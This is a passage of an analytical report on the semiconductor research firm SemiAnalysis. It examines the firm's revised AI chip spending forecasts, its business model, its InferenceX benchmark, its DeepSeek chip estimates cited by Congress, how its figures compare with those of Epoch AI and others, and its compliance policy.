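The firm still expected spending to rise every year, but some coverage missed this. Cailian Press (2026), in *SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭*, wrote that demand for Nvidia's chips could fall by 66 percent. EconoTimes gives the same figure as the cut to Nvidia's forecast computing revenue for 2030, measured against the previous forecast rather than today's sales.

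Spending here means the number of chips multiplied by their average price. 456X Semi-AI attributes the cuts mainly to price, and the 2030 figures support this. Forecast spending for that year fell by 40 percent, while the forecast area of silicon in the chips fell by only 15 percent and the amount of HBM by 12 percent, so spending per unit of silicon fell by about 29 percent. The 2028 figures support the explanation less well, because the HBM forecast for that year fell by 30 percent, slightly more than spending.

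The average price is lower partly because SemiAnalysis assumes lower prices for the same chips. Cailian Press reports that SemiAnalysis cut its assumed price for Feynman, a future Nvidia chip, from about $110,000 to $98,000, and for Feynman's successor from $191,000 to $118,000. A change in the mix of chips probably also lowered the average. EconoTimes reports no change in the forecast volume of Broadcom's custom chips, or in the 2027 and 2028 outlook for Amazon's Trainium. If buyers choose more custom chips and fewer expensive Nvidia ones, the average falls even when no supplier lowers a price.

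SemiAnalysis gave three reasons for the revision: AI labs had added revenue more slowly in the third quarter, investors had become more cautious about financing datacenters, and the midterm elections had delayed 5.8 gigawatts of American capacity. The firm gave the first two more weight, but only the election clearly fell between the two releases. Patel had already described the financing problem on 23 October. According to Wallstreetcn's *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析* (2026), he told a conference that demand for compute was strong, but that projects without a long-term commitment from a hyperscaler could hardly get funding. The earlier release probably lagged behind what the firm's chief executive knew, unless important data on lab revenue arrived in the 11 days between the releases.

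The November figures appear to be the firm's main forecast. EconoTimes presents them as what SemiAnalysis now expects, and Cailian Press found the same numbers in a SemiAnalysis report of 25 November. The newsletter 456X Semi-AI uses the words "downside scenario" in one heading, but its text describes an updated model. SemiAnalysis sends its update notes to subscribers, so these public accounts are second-hand, and the heading may be the newsletter's own wording.

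The forecast for 2029 fell by about $550 billion in less than two weeks, and the size of that change shows the uncertainty better than any single number in the table. Power forecasts fell too, and 456X Semi-AI attributes 60 percent of the reduction for 2030 to lower assumptions about how many watts future chips will use.

### What the firm sells, and to whom

The newsletter has free and paid tiers and more than 318,000 subscribers. A paid subscription includes the full articles but none of the industry models. Core Research gives investors weekly reports on what developments mean for particular companies. The firm also sells consulting, from hourly calls to long-term advisory contracts.

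SemiAnalysis sells to hyperscalers, smaller cloud companies, chipmakers, hedge funds, private equity firms and government agencies. It also writes about many of these customers. Its sales team sets most institutional prices, but the firm publishes a price of $10,000 for its parts list for Nvidia's NVL72.

The Information, a technology news site, has reported 2026 revenue of more than $100 million for SemiAnalysis. If that is right, Patel's comments on costs suggest the firm is very profitable. In Wallstreetcn's *SemiAnalysis最新访谈* (2026), he said the 90-person firm was spending $11 million a year on AI tools, up from an annual rate of less than $100,000 the previous November. He said this was more than a third of the combined cost of staff and AI, which puts that combined cost below $33 million. That figure would not include offices, the hardware laboratory and other expenses. The firm is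 still expanding, with 44 open roles, half of them in research.

The business depends on keeping the detailed data private. SemiAnalysis' *Core Research* describes news travelling from the supply chain to Wall Street and promises to put subscribers at "the second stop, not the last". An investor who learns early that Nvidia has ordered less packaging can trade on it, and a supplier can change its production plans. Publishing the numbers to everyone at once would remove much of that advantage and might expose the people who supplied them. The free articles include enough of the argument to attract readers, and institutions pay for the site lists, shipment tables and assumptions behind it.

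## Who relies on the estimates, and how far they can be checked

Members of Congress, researchers and journalists also use SemiAnalysis' numbers, and Nvidia has used the firm's test results to promote its systems. Outsiders can compare some of these numbers with company accounts or rival estimates. SemiAnalysis does fairly well in most of those comparisons, but its count of DeepSeek's chips, which Congress has cited, is among the hardest to verify.

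### How the firm became a standard source

SemiAnalysis was well known before O'Laughlin joined, probably between May and November 2024. In July 2023 it published an account of the design of GPT-4, which OpenAI had kept secret, and estimated that the model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. The same month it traced the shortage of AI chips to advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. By September 2024 the Financial Times was quoting SemiAnalysis's estimate of H100 prices, according to Epoch AI.

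SemiAnalysis published its tests of AMD's chips on 22 December 2024. O'Laughlin had probably joined by then, but Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen wrote the report. AMD's MI300X was faster than Nvidia's H100 on paper, but they judged it less useful for training large models, largely because Nvidia's software was better. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) cited the result in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* as a warning that a chip's rated speed doesn't show how well it trains models.

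### Nvidia and the InferenceX benchmark

SemiAnalysis now tests many systems with a benchmark called InferenceX, formerly InferenceMAX. It measures inference, which means running a trained model for users. A system can serve many people slowly or a few people quickly, so the benchmark plots how many tokens the system produces per watt at each response speed.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, showed the results in his keynote at the company's conference in March 2026. In NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026), he calls them the most comprehensive inference tests ever done. A year earlier, he had said that Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems would produce 35 times as many tokens per watt as the Hopper generation. Patel accused him of "sandbagging", or deliberately promising too little, because the tests showed a 50-fold gain. Huang told the audience that Patel was "not wrong". Nvidia's marketing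 also cites InferenceX for a gain of "nearly 50x".

That number depends on the test conditions. The gap between two systems changes with response speed and can become very large at speeds the older system can barely reach. The marketing figure is also for the GB300, an upgraded version of Grace Blackwell, so better hardware may explain part of the difference between 35 and 50. Huang said a software update had raised average output on the same system from about 700 tokens a second to nearly 5,000, which would make any earlier test result too low by a factor of seven.

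A benchmark is much easier to check than an estimate of shipments. Anyone with the same hardware, software and AI model can repeat it, and Nvidia's competitors have good reason to complain if it is unfair to them.

### What Congress took from the DeepSeek report

*DeepSeek Debates* reached Congress within ten weeks of publication. Gregory Allen (2025), who directs an AI policy centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, repeated its estimates of DeepSeek's hardware in *DeepSeek*, his testimony to the House science committee on 8 April. He listed 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 older A100s, and server spending of $1.63 billion. He presented these as SemiAnalysis' claims and told the committee that the firm had cited anonymous industry sources.

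Later that month the House Select Committee on China published its own report on DeepSeek. According to Claims Journal (2025), the committee used information from SemiAnalysis to state that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia processors and had ordered thousands more H20s. The 60,000 total matches the 50,000 Hopper chips plus the 10,000 A100s, but it includes chips that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer.

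The committee argued that DeepSeek may have evaded US export controls, but it could have acquired most of the 60,000 chips legally. High-Flyer bought its A100s before the restrictions, and Chinese companies could legally buy H800s until October 2023 and H20s until April 2025. Allen pointed out that only the H100 was never legal to sell in China. Unless DeepSeek bought the other chips after those dates, the case for smuggling depends on the 10,000 H100s, which are a sixth of the total and the chips DeepSeek would have most reason to hide.

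Separate evidence suggests that DeepSeek could have obtained them from smugglers, but doesn't show that it did. Allen cited interviews by The Information with members of eight smuggling networks, each of which had evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. At $40,000 a chip, the eight networks would have sold at least 20,000 H100s in total.

The count also appears in research. Pilz and colleagues recorded 30,000 H20s that DeepSeek "likely owns" but excluded them from their analysis because the chips might not all be in one place. They gave no source, but the number matches SemiAnalysis's. A reader who finds it in testimony, a congressional report and a dataset could easily mistake it for three independent estimates.

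The House Select Committee on China (2025) used SemiAnalysis again in a December letter to the commerce secretary about exports of Nvidia's H200. The committee argued that Huawei's largest system beat Nvidia's only by using more than five times as many chips, and it quoted SemiAnalysis' statement that China has "no power constraints, just silicon constraints". The quotation probably comes from the report on Huawei's system listed on O'Laughlin's profile. If so, he was an author of both SemiAnalysis reports that the committee used.

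### How researchers and journalists use the figures

Epoch AI's public dataset on AI chip sales uses SemiAnalysis' estimates of Nvidia's prices, how quickly Amazon increased production of its Trainium chips, and Huawei's output in 2025. Other analysts had published lower counts of Huawei's newest chip, but Epoch AI preferred SemiAnalysis' number because it was more detailed and the firm knew the industry better.

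Epoch AI's figure for Huawei therefore can't be used to check SemiAnalysis' figure. The same problem can affect newspapers. In an article quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, The New York Times said the AI industry's secrecy made global computing capacity hard to measure. It had relied on estimates from groups including Epoch AI, Cleanview and SemiAnalysis, but Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis are partly the same source, at least for chips.

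Pilz and colleagues collected details of about 500 AI supercomputers and wanted to know what share of the world's AI chips these contained. They didn't have SemiAnalysis's chip data, so they estimated total production from press reports and their own calculations. Their estimate was 9.6 to 13.1 million chips, of which their dataset covered 1.2 million, or about a tenth.

Pilz and colleagues gave a wide range because the public evidence was poor. Their estimate for the H100 and H200 alone ran from 2.5 to 4.5 million chips. They cited an article whose headline is about the H100 for sales of half a million A100s in one quarter. SemiAnalysis sells quarterly estimates of the same quantities, but Pilz and colleagues wrote that commercial databases like its datacenter model are closed to public analysis and usually don't disclose their methods or sources. They used the firm's newsletter mainly as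 one of many sources for finding supercomputers.

### How the numbers compare with others

SemiAnalysis has published enough figures for a few direct comparisons:

| Quantity | SemiAnalysis | Other figure |
|---|---:|---:|
| TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers, 2025 | 1.19 million | 1.28 million (Epoch AI) |
| Average price of an H100 or H200 | $24,000 | $25,000 (from Huang's totals) |
| Price of a GB200 NVL72 system | $3.2–3.5 million | $2.6 million (HSBC) |
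| Huawei's Ascend AI chips, 2025 | 805,000 | 700,000 (Bernstein); 200,000 (US Commerce Department) |

The wafer figures are the best test, because Epoch AI used a different method. It divided the revenue that TSMC reports for its 3-nanometre process by an assumed price of $20,000 a wafer. Its count was 4 to 13 percent higher than SemiAnalysis' in each quarter, and about 8 percent higher over the year. Epoch AI suspects its fixed price was too low for some quarters. Dividing TSMC's revenue by SemiAnalysis' count gives an average price of about $21,600, which is within Epoch AI's plausible range of $17,000 to $22,000, so the two counts are compatible. But these wafers also go into phones and other products, so the comparison tests the firm's estimate of supply better than its count of AI chips.

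SemiAnalysis' estimate of Hopper chip prices can be checked against Nvidia's own numbers. Huang said the company had sold 4 million H100s and H200s outside China for $100 billion, an average of $25,000. SemiAnalysis' estimate for 2024 was only 4 percent lower. But Huang's totals look rounded. Epoch AI calculated from Nvidia's accounts that Hopper revenue was closer to $126 billion, which would put the average at around $30,000 and make SemiAnalysis' estimate about a fifth too low. Some of that revenue may have come from servers and other products.

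For the NVL72, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, SemiAnalysis' price estimate is 23 to 35 percent above HSBC's. Epoch AI's sources don't show which is more accurate. Buyers pay different prices, and the estimates may cover different dates or amounts of equipment.

SemiAnalysis and Bernstein, an investment research firm, agree more closely on Huawei's total chip output than on the mix of models. SemiAnalysis expected 653,000 of the newer 910C and 152,000 of the older 910B, while Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. Because the 910C is about two and a half times as fast, SemiAnalysis' estimate implies about 45 percent more computing power than Bernstein's, with only 15 percent more chips.

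The Commerce Department's count was a quarter of SemiAnalysis'. Epoch AI thinks the department may have left out chips that Huawei made with foreign parts. That is plausible, since Allen testified that TSMC had made a large number of chips for Huawei through shell companies. If so, both counts could be right. SemiAnalysis' number would show how many chips Huawei could sell in 2025, and the department's would be a better guide to what China could make without imports.

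SemiAnalysis was right that Musk had exaggerated the growth of the world's AI compute, but its own March 2024 estimate of 50 to 60 percent a quarter also looks much too high. At that rate, the total would grow to between five and six and a half times its size in a year. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated that it slightly more than doubled in 2024, from the equivalent of 4 million H100s to 8.5 million. Dean called the public information "scarce and uncertain", and SemiAnalysis may have been describing a short burst of growth, but the gap is too wide for ordinary counting errors to explain.

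### Paywalls and missing error ranges

Because of SemiAnalysis's paywall, only subscribers could check its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips against Amazon's own figure. Amazon disclosed in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million of them. Epoch AI had first estimated 2.5 million, and it publicly acknowledged the error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* notes that SemiAnalysis had published only the relative growth of Trainium production, without the number of chips.

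The growth figure looks reasonable. SemiAnalysis estimated that Amazon's suppliers made four times as many Trainium2 chips in 2025 as in 2024. Applying that ratio to Amazon's total gives 1.12 million chips for 2025, close to the 1.1 million that the bank Morgan Stanley had forecast in February of that year. Amazon's total suggests that Morgan Stanley's forecast was about right, and the public can check this because the forecast gave a number of chips.

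SemiAnalysis can fairly defend its paywall, since subscriptions pay for the research and the firm might lose sources if it published everything. But it could still release old forecasts once they had lost their commercial value, so that everyone could compare them with what happened.

The datacenter estimates are easier for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes the group's free database of large AI sites. SemiAnalysis has released a free video on the ten largest AI datacenters in its model, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026). People can compare the two for the biggest sites, but SemiAnalysis's model covers thousands of others.

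Many of SemiAnalysis' public estimates also come without error ranges. Epoch AI treats outside analysts' counts for the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon, including SemiAnalysis', as single numbers because the analysts don't publish the models behind them. A range can be useful even when the main estimate is poor. One of Epoch AI's models for Trainium2 gave a central estimate of 1.9 million chips, well above Amazon's figure of 1.4 million, but its 90 percent range of 1.3 to 2.7 million included Amazon's figure. SemiAnalysis' DeepSeek report gave members of Congress no comparable range for its estimate of 10,000 H100s.

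### Customers, investments and the compliance policy

Many of the companies that SemiAnalysis assesses in public are also its customers, so a harsh article could lose it a sale or a source. But hedge funds pay it for accurate numbers, and competing chipmakers would notice if it favoured one of them. Nvidia has benefited from both the AMD tests and InferenceX, yet EconoTimes reported that the forecasts SemiAnalysis cut in November 2026 included Nvidia's revenue. Cutting that forecast would be odd for a firm trying to please Nvidia, though it doesn't rule out bias in a particular test.

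SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Policies* deals mainly with share trading. The firm restricts its staff from trading hundreds of chip and AI securities, along with any others that feature prominently in recent or forthcoming articles. It monitors their accounts and trains them each year on handling confidential information that could move a share price. The version on the firm's main website, *Compliance Polices*, also requires approval before every trade. The rules cover all personnel, so they should apply to O'Laughlin, who also writes about chip companies for investors at Fabricated Knowledge.

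The firm hired an outside company to help set up this programme. SemiAnalysis says its research practices meet the standards of FINRA, which oversees American brokers, but it isn't a FINRA member. It doesn't set target prices or tell clients to buy or sell shares, which removes one common conflict of interest in investment research. Its forecasts of revenue and profit can still affect what investors do.

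The published policy has no rule about stakes in private companies, although many AI firms are private. It also doesn't cover what SemiAnalysis should disclose when it writes about a customer, or when a manufacturer lends or gives it hardware to test. The staff handbook may cover these cases, but readers can't tell from the public rules.

The policy also holds the newsletter to a lower standard than the firm's institutional research. A supervisory analyst with a Series 16 qualification, the American licence for approving research reports, must review institutional research before publication. Newsletter articles don't need that review, and one of them, *DeepSeek Debates*, was the source of the chip count that Congress used.
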